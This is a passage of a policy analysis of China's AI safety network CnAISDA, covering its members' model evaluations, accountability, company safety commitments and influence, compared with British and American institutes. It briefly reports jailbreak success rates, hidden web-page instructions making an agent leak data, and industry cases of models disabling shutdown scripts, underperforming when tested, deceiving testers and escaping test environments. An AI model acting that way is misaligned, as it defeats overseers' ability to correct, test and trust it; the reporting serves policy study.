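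The two kinds of test also need different methods. A test for forbidden speech mostly measures whether a model will give prohibited answers, so testers ask sensitive questions and count how often it does. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A test for catastrophic risk largely measures what a model is able to do, which refusals can conceal. To find out whether a model could help with a pathogen, testers have to elicit its best performance, if necessary by removing its safeguards.

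Many evaluations fall between the two. The Shanghai laboratory's chemical tests measured both a model's chemical knowledge and how often it refused to share it. The refusal measurement resembles a censorship test, but it concerns weapons rather than political events. A high refusal rate is a real safeguard for a closed model but a weak one for an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away.

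The Shanghai laboratory's published work is more clearly about catastrophic risk than any other member's. CAICT's benchmark now also covers catastrophic risk, but its published results so far mostly concern ordinary reliability and harmful requests. A foreign institute that wants to compare tests for biological or loss-of-control risks should therefore probably start with the Shanghai laboratory.

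### Good work outside the network

Chinese expertise also exists outside CnAISDA. In February 2026, Beijing-AISI released its own set of tests, which *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents as a framework for evaluating and governing frontier risks. *The Safety Tests Frontier AI Actually Fails* (2026), on the blog Intelligibberish, reports some of the results second-hand. Claude models resisted attempts to break their safeguards well, while such attempts succeeded more than 30% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Llama had looked safe when the testers asked for harmful things directly, because those requests almost never succeeded. Even Claude failed many of the tests of how agents behave when they act on their own.

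Of the benchmark's 21 authors, 17 list both Beijing-AISI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation as affiliations. The institute is a member of CnAISDA, but Beijing-AISI is not. Since largely the same people work inside and outside the network, the benchmark isn't the work of a separate rival team, but the authors' second affiliation isn't enough to make it CnAISDA's own.

Concordia AI does something that no member is known to do, which is to track the risks of many models over time. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It scores models for capability and for safety and calculates a risk index in each area. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, the platform followed models from 15 developers. Over the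 previous year, the highest risk index on record had risen by:

- 31% for cyber offence
- 38% for biology
- 17% for chemistry
- 50% for loss of control

Reasoning models were much more capable than others but about equally safe, so they made up most of the models that combined high capability with low safety. The best CyBench score had risen from 25% to 40% in a year. Four models outperformed human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols, and only 40% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions in one biology test. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk. Risk indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax had risen early and then fallen in every area except loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan had become much riskier in biology.

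The 2026 editions are more worrying. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* summarised the first-quarter report as showing better safeguards against misuse but no progress on loss of control. Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may explain part of the rise, since changing the tests can change an index even when the models stay the same. Still, the direction is the same as in the first report, and the Shanghai laboratory's July 2025 finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence is now dated.

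### Who would test a model first

The British and Chinese arrangements differ most when a developer is about to publish the weights of a powerful model. Nobody can withdraw the weights after release, so an outside test is most useful before then.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third behind those two on a harder test of turning flaws into working attacks. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also listed 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects.

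Suppose that another developer, with a model of the same size and the same two weeks, wants an independent test.

In Britain, the developer would contact the AI Security Institute, which has tested frontier models for three years. The institute explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, so a company risks little by contacting it. In China, the developer could write to CnAISDA's address at Tsinghua, but the network could only pass on the request. The developer would have to choose among CAICT, the Shanghai laboratory, Beijing-AISI and Concordia AI, or go to a private security firm. Z.ai chose what it called security partners. Axios does not name them, but they may have included a member of CnAISDA.

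The tester then needs the right kind of access, which by the standard of Tse and colleagues means the weights and permission to retrain the model. The British institute has found vulnerabilities in unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but those were closed models, whose developers have good reason not to share the weights. A developer that is about to publish its weights has less to lose by sharing them two weeks early, so in principle a Chinese tester could get full access by asking. But no member is known to have tested another developer's frontier model before release. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 study covered only models that were already available to the public.

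GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would fill all 640 gigabytes of memory on the eight A100s that the Shanghai laboratory used in 2025. Compressed to one byte per parameter, they would leave enough memory to run the model. Retraining the whole model would take about 5,100 gigabytes, or at least 64 such chips, by the common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter. Methods that change only a small part of the model need much less memory, and a tester with two weeks would probably use those first.

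The British government promised its institute priority access to national supercomputers at the start. The Shanghai laboratory trains its own models and must have far more than eight chips, but its managers would have to divert chips from other work, and nobody at CnAISDA can order them to do so.

Britain's AI Security Institute also has permanent teams. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, hacking, and working without supervision. The institute's testers found that models had gone from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to completing some expert-level ones in 2025. The institute's head can move people to an urgent case. In China, a developer might need one member of the association for hacking tests and another for biology, each with its own contract and priorities.

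Two weeks is short even for specialists. CAISI, the American center, reported finishing its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the weights came out. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 study ended 43 days after the newest model it covered was released, though it also covered 17 others. A Chinese member that started from scratch after the developer's call would probably have time for only a few of the tests.

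The tester could not stop the release in either country. The British institute would send its findings to the developer and hope for fixes. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that it planned much the same, completing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards before publishing. The company did release the weights, under a licence that lets people modify the model freely.

Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice. Three of the eight contributors to their framework work for Z.ai, and their source is the company's own statement. It describes partners evaluating the model in controlled settings, but does not prove that anyone outside the company had the weights or tried to remove the safeguards.

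The example makes Britain's position look stronger than it is, because the institute's early access depends on companies that want to cooperate with it, and the most capable open-weight models come from China. There is no sign that Z.ai offered the institute GLM-5.3 in advance. For models like this one, the British testers and the American center have to wait for the public release, so a well-organised Chinese tester would be more useful to the world than a British one.

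### Whether pooling works

Supporters of the network design can argue that it avoids duplication. Britain had to recruit staff for a new institute, whereas China already had people at CAICT, Tsinghua and the Shanghai laboratory who knew how to test models. A new Chinese agency might well have hired from those same organisations and left the country with no more expertise than before.

The point about talent is right, since the members have done real work and China didn't have to wait for a new body to hire anyone. But that would be equally true if CnAISDA had never existed. In the best-documented cases, the members' important partners were outside the network. The Shanghai laboratory developed its framework with Concordia AI, and the Institute of Automation's researchers published their benchmark with Beijing-AISI.

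There is also little sign that duplication has fallen. The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, which wrote the framework together, have both run CyBench and biological troubleshooting tests on overlapping sets of models. CAICT, Tsinghua and Beijing-AISI each have their own benchmarks. Some repetition is useful, because a second team can catch the first one's mistakes and developers find it harder to train a model to pass several different tests. But this is the duplication one would expect from separate organisations, and pooling was supposed to reduce it.

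The network also hasn't published a common test suite. Without one, a foreign institute can't ask how a model did on "the Chinese tests", and a developer can choose the tester whose methods suit it best. At the first meeting of TC260's working group, in March 2026, Zhou Bowen called for countries to explore recognising each other's evaluation results. That will be difficult until Chinese organisations recognise one another's results. They seem more likely to agree on common tests in the working group than in CnAISDA, because Wei Kai of CAICT is one of Zhou's deputies there.

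The members' conflicts of interest are harder to resolve. The Shanghai laboratory develops the Intern series of models, and BAAI and the Institute of Automation have also built large models. Z.ai describes itself as a product of technology transfer from Tsinghua, which hosts the network. The Shanghai laboratory's 2025 study covered 18 models, none of them its own. This meant the laboratory didn't have to evaluate its own work, but it left its models out of the best Chinese risk assessment of that year.

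There is no evidence that such interests have distorted any results. Concordia AI gave its best risk ratings to American models, and Claude seems to have done well in Beijing-AISI's tests, so Chinese evaluators are evidently free to publish comparisons that favour foreign models. The conflict is more likely to affect access, since a company has reason not to hand an unreleased model to a laboratory that is building a competitor, however honest the testers are. The British institute avoids this problem because it doesn't build frontier models for the market. Among CnAISDA's technically strong members, CAICT is probably the least affected, but it belongs to a ministry whose job is to help the industry grow.

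## To whom a network answers

The industry ministry can ask the head of CAICT to explain a bad safety test, and can replace that person if the explanation is poor. No public source names an office with the same power over CnAISDA, which makes its accountability a problem.

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defined accountability more narrowly in a 2007 article, "Analysing and Assessing Accountability", as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, court, auditor, superior or professional body. The obligation can be informal, and the consequence may be only a damaged reputation.

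Transparency helps a forum but does not create one, because a body can publish everything it does without having to answer to anyone. CnAISDA's Paris document blurs this distinction. The heading of its fourth proposal calls for a "transparent and accountable cooperation mechanism", but the text below it, which Singer and colleagues reprint, is about sharing information and developing platforms together and doesn't specify who would answer to whom.

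Control is broader than accountability. A ministry that tells an institute what to test next year controls it, but has not asked it to account for anything. Independence concerns who can interfere with a body's judgement while it works. A body can be both independent and accountable. Judges, for example, decide cases without instructions from the government but must give reasons, which a higher court can reject.

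### Eight members, five chains of command

DigiChina noted at the launch that some of CnAISDA's members sit under ministries and that all are subject to state supervision. However, the members do not all have the same supervisor.

| Member | Authority above it | Main public funding | Who chooses its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University, Peking University | Ministry of Education | Central government | The Party's central leadership |
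| CAICT, CCID | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Work for the ministry and other agencies | The ministry |
| Institute of Automation | Chinese Academy of Sciences, which reports to the State Council | Central government, through the academy | The academy |
| BAAI | Beijing's city government, with the science ministry | Mostly the city | Its council, probably with the city's approval |
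| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Shanghai's city government | Mostly the city | Probably the city, or the founders with its approval |

The entries for the universities, the two think tanks and the academy follow from their place in the Chinese state. The three laboratories belong to a newer type of research institution with looser rules, so the entries for their funding and appointments are less certain.

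The five chains meet only at the State Council and the Party leadership. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier and head of the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, as China's top science and technology official. If CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory disagreed about CnAISDA's work and neither gave way, someone at about his level would have to settle it, and officials of that rank are unlikely to spend much time on a dispute over safety tests.

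The members are accountable to their own superiors. University presidents, for example, are generally Party officials, according to Singer and colleagues, and probably have to explain themselves more often than the head of the British institute does. But those superiors have other priorities, with the education ministry focused on teaching and research and the industry ministry on growth. CnAISDA is a sideline for every member, and a dean who handled it badly would be unlikely to lose their job.

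### "With the support of the government"

The most direct official statement about CnAISDA's standing came on 26 July 2025, at the association's three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in Shanghai. Huo Fupeng, who directs the Center for Innovation-Driven Development at the National Development and Reform Commission, described CnAISDA as the work of several institutions "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). No official had publicly confirmed this before.

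Huo's remark makes it very unlikely that the founders exaggerated their backing. The setting is further evidence that they did not, since the plenary was one of the conference's three main forums and Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened it.

The remark does not establish whether the commission supervises CnAISDA. "Support" can mean money and instructions, or that nobody objected. Huo credited the institutions with founding CnAISDA and did not claim that his commission oversees it. His centre is a subordinate institution of the commission, not one of its policy departments, so he may have been relaying a decision others had made. To count as CnAISDA's forum in Bovens's sense, the commission would need to be able to demand a report, criticise it and impose consequences.

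A year later, the Institute for AI International Governance again described CnAISDA as representing China, but did not name a ministry that it reports to. Under Chinese law, a national association normally registers with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and has a government or Party body as its supervising unit, which checks its conduct and reviews its annual report. No published account of CnAISDA mentions registration. An informal network of institutions may not need to register, so the English word "Association" may suggest a legal status that the body doesn't have.

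### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a government decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. It is even harder when the harm comes from a failure to act.

Suppose someone uses a Chinese open-weight model to work on a pathogen, and no member of CnAISDA had tested the model for biological risk. This could easily happen, because the Shanghai laboratory's risk analysis of February 2026 left out biology and chemistry, and CAICT's published results have mostly been about other things. No member had a duty to do the missing tests.

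Bovens described four ways to assign responsibility in such cases, and an investigator could try each of them on CnAISDA:

- Hold the organisation responsible as a whole. CnAISDA has no staff or budget of its own and never promised to test models, so there is little to blame and nothing to punish.
- Hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. CnAISDA has not named a director, and its best-known experts have no authority over the other members' testers.
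- Hold every member responsible for the failure of the group. Peking University would then share the blame for the Shanghai laboratory's choice of tests, which would be unfair.
- Hold each member responsible for its own contribution. This is the fairest approach, but here each member could truthfully reply that the missing test was not its job.

The last approach works much better for a mistaken test than for a missing one. If the Shanghai laboratory publishes a wrong result, other scientists can find the error and the laboratory's reputation will suffer. Academic publication makes this scrutiny possible, though more so for some members than others. CAICT withholds the names of the models it tests, so outsiders can't repeat its tests on a particular model.

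Having several testers also makes it more likely that someone catches a risk. For example, Concordia AI, whose monitoring platform covers biology, might notice a dangerous model that the members had missed. But Concordia AI is outside the network and has no obligation to CnAISDA.

Britain's arrangement reduces the problem but does not remove it. In 2023 the government gave its institute a remit that included chemical and biological weapons, so a parliamentary committee could reasonably ask its head why nobody had tested a particular model. But the developer would still share the blame, and the institute has never accepted responsibility for decisions to release models. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 made the problem worse by spreading work on frontier models across more agencies, whose officials could blame one another if a dangerous model were released.

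### What the companies promised

Accountability matters most where CnAISDA lends its name to companies' promises. These promises began with the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the alliance's AI Safety Commitments, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

Most Chinese companies had not signed the equivalent international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign at the time. MiniMax and another start-up, 01.AI, joined in Paris in February 2025. The alliance therefore got promises from several important developers, including DeepSeek, that had not signed the Seoul commitments.

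At the WAIC plenary in July 2025, the head of CAICT and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and CCID presented an expanded version, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, in the name of CnAISDA's members. It contains seven commitments:

1. Set up a safety team with a named leader, define a baseline for acceptable risk, and take suitable precautions when releasing open models.
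2. Have specialists attack each model before its release or update to find weaknesses.
3. Protect training data against tampering, and customers' data against leaks.
4. Monitor the security of the hardware and software that run the model, and prepare for incidents.
5. Tell the public about safety practices and about each model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. Do research on frontier safety, and assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings.
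7. Take part in international exchanges on safety, and help to spread AI skills.

According to Concordia AI, the first five had not changed since December. The sixth gained the passage on misuse but lost the original's references to AI agents and to embodied AI, such as robots. It also does not define the frontier risks that companies are supposed to prevent. The seventh was new.

Some of these promises are specific enough to check. A company either has a safety team or doesn't, and it can show records of tests before a release. The risk baseline is much weaker, because each company sets its own and it only has to be realistic. The Seoul commitments are more demanding on this point, since developers promise to set thresholds at which they will act to reduce a risk. But in October 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance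 elsewhere was patchy.

### Did DeepSeek drop out?

AI Frontiers also reported that DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, was "conspicuously absent" from the second round, seven months after the first. But DeepSeek and the other original signatories all seem to have stayed. Concordia AI found five new companies on the commitments' website in July 2025 (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) alongside the original 17, and CAICT's January 2026 research report on AI safety governance put the total at 22.

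The two accounts may refer to different documents. The alliance's 2024 document is a pledge by companies, whereas CnAISDA's members launched the 2025 framework themselves. DeepSeek could still be bound by the pledge without having endorsed the framework. This confusion is a weakness, because outsiders should not have to compare totals to find out which company has promised what.

The framework's wording adds to the confusion. Its "we" refers to CnAISDA's members, who promise to treat the commitments as their own code of conduct. But most of the seven commitments are ones that only a model developer can keep, and Tsinghua cannot keep them on behalf of a developer such as Alibaba.

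### Who checks

CAICT follows up with the companies. It asked them to send details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. According to its report, 18 companies disclosed their work in July, and the website presents 43 examples. Subjects of the examples include team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

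The 18 companies disclosed 43 examples in the first seven months, which is more than many voluntary schemes produce in that time. However, unless several companies share an example, that is little more than two per company, for six original commitments. Concordia AI called the disclosures fairly generic and found little detail about individual companies' practices.

CAICT's report also makes clear that, as of January 2026, nobody was systematically checking whether the companies' disclosures were true. It recommends that the industry use trial environments and outside partners in future to check that companies' statements are accurate and their measures work. No results of such checks had come to light by December 2026.

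CAICT is an awkward choice to judge whether companies keep their commitments, because it drafted those commitments and collects the evidence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, it has a central role in national standards, safety evaluations and the commitments. Several other members also have conflicts of interest, and CAICT's is that its ministry promotes the industry.

The framework is open to oversight by "all stakeholders" but gives no particular person the right to demand an answer. It has no complaints procedure and no penalty for a breach, not even removal from the list. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies the original document as encouraging self-regulation.

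The companies may take the promises more seriously than the text requires, because CAICT is an arm of the ministry that oversees their industry. Concordia AI saw the early follow-up as a sign of serious intent. But CAICT would apply any such pressure in private, so a foreign customer or safety institute can't tell whether it has ever done so.

Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is better evidence of the company's caution than of the scheme's effect. The company had promised to test models before release and to take precautions with open ones, and it says it did both. But there is no sign that the alliance or CnAISDA asked for the delay or reviewed the tests.

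American companies have not kept their promises well either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a July report from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, while DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral failed. Unlike the Chinese scheme, the institute names and judges companies, but it has no way to punish them beyond embarrassment.

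### A head whom politicians can question, and remove

A standalone institute is a single, identifiable body that a forum such as a legislature can hold to account. In Britain, ministers answer to Parliament for the AI Security Institute, and the most senior civil servant in its department has to defend its spending before the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In the United States, Congress sets the funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and can summon its head.

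None of this guarantees that legislators will ask good questions, since few of them understand model evaluation and much of the most sensitive work is secret. But a committee that wants to know why the institute stopped testing for a certain risk knows whom to invite, while a Chinese legislator with the same question about CnAISDA would have to write to eight organisations.

The line of command that makes these questions possible also lets politicians interfere. In April 2026, according to the Asia Society, the White House pushed out the American center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. It objected to Burns's previous job as a researcher at Anthropic, which had been in disputes with the Department of War and with David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI.

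A conflict of interest was a reasonable concern. The center tests models from Anthropic and its competitors, and a director who had just left one of these companies might favour it or seem to. The usual remedy is to keep the director out of decisions about the former employer, and removing Burns went much further. The White House was exercising control over who held the post. This was not accountability in Bovens's sense, because after four days Burns had hardly any conduct to explain.

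The reported pause in the center's evaluation reports in June damaged accountability more directly. The center reported on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete. A pause that applied only to American models would be worse than a complete one, because the public would see the weaknesses of foreign models but not of domestic ones.

Congress, outside scientists and the public all need the center's reports to judge its work. An order from one superior can therefore make a body less accountable to everyone else. Bovens's definition helps show that a body under tight political control is not necessarily highly accountable.

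CnAISDA has no director to dismiss, and a minister who wanted to stop its members from publishing would have to go through five chains of command. The industry ministry, for example, can silence CAICT but not the Shanghai laboratory. This may protect CnAISDA from a single minister better than a standalone institute would be, but it would offer little protection from the Party leadership, which has authority over all five chains.

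Outsiders would also be less likely to hear about interference in CnAISDA. The American interventions became public within months, and members of Congress could ask about them. If a Chinese ministry told a think tank to withhold a result, the order would probably stay secret, so the lack of reported interference is weak evidence of independence. For a government that wants results it can rely on, the British institute currently has the better arrangement, because it has a clear superior and there is no known equivalent of the American interventions. The British government could interfere in much the same way, but as far as anyone knows, it has so far chosen not to.

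### When a body without powers needs a forum

A defender of the network could reply that CnAISDA has too little power to need this much accountability. It can't block a model, fine a company or demand access to its systems, and it has no known public budget. Auditors and annual reports could easily cost more than the association itself. This reply is mostly right for an organiser of conferences, because little harm follows if nobody has to answer for who is invited to the Shanghai dialogue.

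CnAISDA has no regulatory powers, but it still needs to answer to someone once other people rely on what it tells them. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, yet a wrong result from it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Similarly, a foreign government might take fewer precautions because a body that represents China had assured it that Chinese laboratories test for biological risks. Someone then needs to be able to ask whether the assurance was true.

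CnAISDA has needed to answer to someone for the company commitments since July 2025, when its members put their names to a framework that companies can cite as proof of good conduct, even though nobody was systematically checking the companies' disclosures. The need would grow if other countries began to accept Chinese test results, because a testing mistake in Shanghai could then put a dangerous model on the market in Singapore. It would also grow if developers gave members their unreleased models, since some members build competing ones.

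Fixing the commitments would take few resources. The alliance could publish a list showing which promises each company has backed with evidence, ask an outside evaluator to check a sample, and remove companies that refuse to cooperate. China could do this without a new agency, but a member would have to be willing to embarrass the companies it works with, and CAICT has little reason to do so.

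## Influence on Chinese policy

With no ministry of its own, CnAISDA can affect Chinese policy only by persuading people who hold power. Influence of this kind is hard to measure, and it helps to separate three things that people tend to run together:

- Formal power to decide belongs to an office whose approval a rule or a product needs. Laws and regulations record who has it.
- A recognised advisory role means that officials consult a body as a matter of routine, for example by giving it a seat on a drafting committee. Appointment notices usually record it.
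- Personal access to leaders belongs to an individual who can write to a minister or brief one. It often leaves no public trace, and people keep it when they change jobs.

CnAISDA has no formal power, but several of its experts clearly have personal access to policymakers. It is uncertain whether the network has an advisory role of its own or only contains people and institutions that already had one.

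### Who decides

| Body | Main powers over AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Online content, data and algorithms; registration of generative AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, industry standards, a national database of software vulnerabilities |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy and funding |
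| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency | Planning and investment; data policy, through the National Data Administration |
| Ministry of Public Security, the police | Network security in companies, cybercrime |
| Ministry of State Security | Intelligence and threats to the state |

The internet regulator has the most direct control over developers. The Asia Society describes the regulator's registration system as the main clearance that a generative AI service needs. The agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps to explain why China's binding AI rules have mostly been about political content. A Party commission whose members include Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, oversees the agency. The Asia Society expects the regulator's threat assessments to reach the top leadership quickly through this commission.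 CnAISDA has no known equivalent channel to the leadership.

China usually turns a new concern about AI into binding requirements in stages. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee that works under the regulator's guidance, first describes the risk in a general document and lists the standards needed to address it. Working groups of companies, laboratories and agencies then draft the standards and publish them for comment. Most national standards are only recommended, but the regulator can require companies to meet them. It can also write binding rules, often jointly with other ministries. The National People's Congress can pass a law, but this takes much longer.

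Labeling requirements for AI-generated content went through most of these stages in a year. TC260 published its first general framework in September 2024 and a draft map of the necessary standards in January 2025. In March 2025, the regulator and three other agencies issued a mandatory standard and rules requiring labels, both of which took effect that September. Experts can influence such a process most at the start, before the ministries have taken positions.

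In early 2026, the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, showed who acts in China when a new risk appears. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, the industry ministry issued the first warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT, the national emergency response centre for cybersecurity, warned about hidden instructions on web pages that trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the program's mascot, and TC260 drafted a guide to safe installation and use. Researchers at Tsinghua and CAICT also published security work on OpenClaw, but under their own institutions' names. CnAISDA's absence is not very surprising, since most of this was ordinary cybersecurity, but the response shows that the ministries already have a routine for AI risks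 and can carry it out without the network.

### The Politburo session of April 2025

The most ambitious claim about CnAISDA's influence is that it extended to Xi Jinping. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi told them that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. About ten weeks earlier, CnAISDA had circulated proposals in Paris that included early warning of catastrophic risks. The Chinese versions of Xi's remarks and the proposals both use the word *yujing* for warning.

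Singer and colleagues thought the speech suggested that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking and laying a foundation for regulation. This is plausible because the group's members hold official positions. Zeng Yi, for example, sits on the national expert committee on AI governance that Xue Lan chairs.

However, these people had access to policymakers long before CnAISDA existed. Fu Ying led work on a set of AI principles in 2019, one of which was that AI should be safe and controllable. In 2021, Xue chaired the science ministry's advisory body when it published ethical norms calling for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi sent Andrew Yao a public letter of praise in mid-2024.

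Peking University, now a member of CnAISDA, had even more direct access to China's leaders. In October 2018 one of its professors, Gao Wen, lectured at a Politburo study session on AI, where Xi was already asking for AI that was safe, reliable and controllable. Three years later, the Carnegie Endowment notes, Gao co-wrote a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence and the technical measures needed to control them. The lecturer at the April 2025 session was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA.

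Xi's wording is also weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence. "Monitoring and early warning" and "emergency response" come from China's 2007 emergency management law, and officials use the same terms for floods and epidemics. The leadership was also moving in this direction before CnAISDA launched. The Third Plenum called for a supervision system in July 2024. In January 2025, a few weeks before the launch, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told an audience in Davos that nobody can accelerate with confidence in a car with unreliable brakes.

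Officials' response to the speech is better evidence than its wording. On 22 September 2025, TC260 released guidelines on emergency response for AI, which AI Safety in China links to Xi's call. They cover three kinds of incident: harmful or illegal content, data security, and cyberattacks such as tampering with a model. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, the highest of which includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies are to set up response teams, monitor their models, contain incidents and report serious ones to regulators. The guidelines mention AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and do not mention loss of control.

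If Xi's words came from scholars who fear that AI could cause human extinction, this was a disappointing result for them. It looks more like the work of cybersecurity officials applying an established procedure to a new technology. But the officials may have started with the incidents they knew how to handle, and the same procedure could later cover worse ones.

Singer and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it refers to CnAISDA's members rather than the association itself. They expected its real effect to come through the higher standing of its members. Over many years, Yao, Xue and the others very probably helped make catastrophic risk a respectable subject in Beijing. But that makes CnAISDA at least as much a product of their influence as a cause of it, since they might never have won the government's backing without their access to officials. Showing that the network added something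 would require a case in which officials sought these experts out because of it.

No case is known in which CnAISDA has influenced Chinese policy. In February 2026, after its launch, the UN General Assembly appointed two Chinese members to its scientific panel on AI, Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Neither heads a CnAISDA member institution, and both are best known for work on applying AI. Zeng Yi, who had served on an earlier UN advisory body, was not appointed. The appointments are weak evidence of whom Beijing listens to, because the UN made them and the panel's members serve in a personal capacity.

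### What TC260 says about catastrophic risk

TC260 has revised its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, and the changes are the best public record of how officials' views are developing. The first version offered few remedies for dangerous misuse or loss of control. Geopolitechs called that version a "declaration" and the second an "instruction manual".

Version 2.0, from September 2025, discusses both dangers more fully. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), TC260 warned that terrorists might use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and proposed keeping such sensitive material out of the training data. It also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but proposed only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread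 from one model to another. On loss of control, it wanted humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

The second version also introduced a way of grading risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists five levels, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading, through which the method could be put directly into practice.

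TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, goes a good deal further on loss of control. Its preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself, at a pace and in directions that people may fail to predict or control. The committee adds that models may take permissions they have not received, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It gives examples from reports in the industry:

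- Some models rewrote or disabled the script that was meant to shut them down, and carried on with their task.
- Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Models seeking better test scores broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems.

The committee warns that people can now misuse AI to launch complex cyberattacks by typing instructions in everyday language. Separately, it warns that an AI agent with a legitimate goal might decide on its own that breaking into a system is the best way to achieve it.

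TC260 also calls for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks, and repeats Xi's formula of monitoring, warning and emergency response, this time to keep AI under human control. These measures are much closer to CnAISDA's Paris proposals than the 2025 emergency guidelines were, but the framework still makes innovation the "first priority".

None of the three versions of the framework is binding, but companies would be unwise to ignore them. 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state television interview on a Hangzhou news site, quotes the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, who compares the new framework to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company.

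### Who drafted the frameworks

The internet regulator guided all three versions. CNCERT organised the drafting of version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgements list leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice on Xinhua's website, names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's own centre for data and technology as working with TC260. It describes the other participants only as specialist bodies, research institutes and companies.

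Some of CnAISDA's members may well be among those research institutes, but the regulator runs the project and chooses whom to invite, and it doesn't need a network to do that. Sheehan and Singer credited version 2.0 to a broad coalition of experts around TC260 and did not mention CnAISDA, although Singer had published the main study of the association four months earlier.

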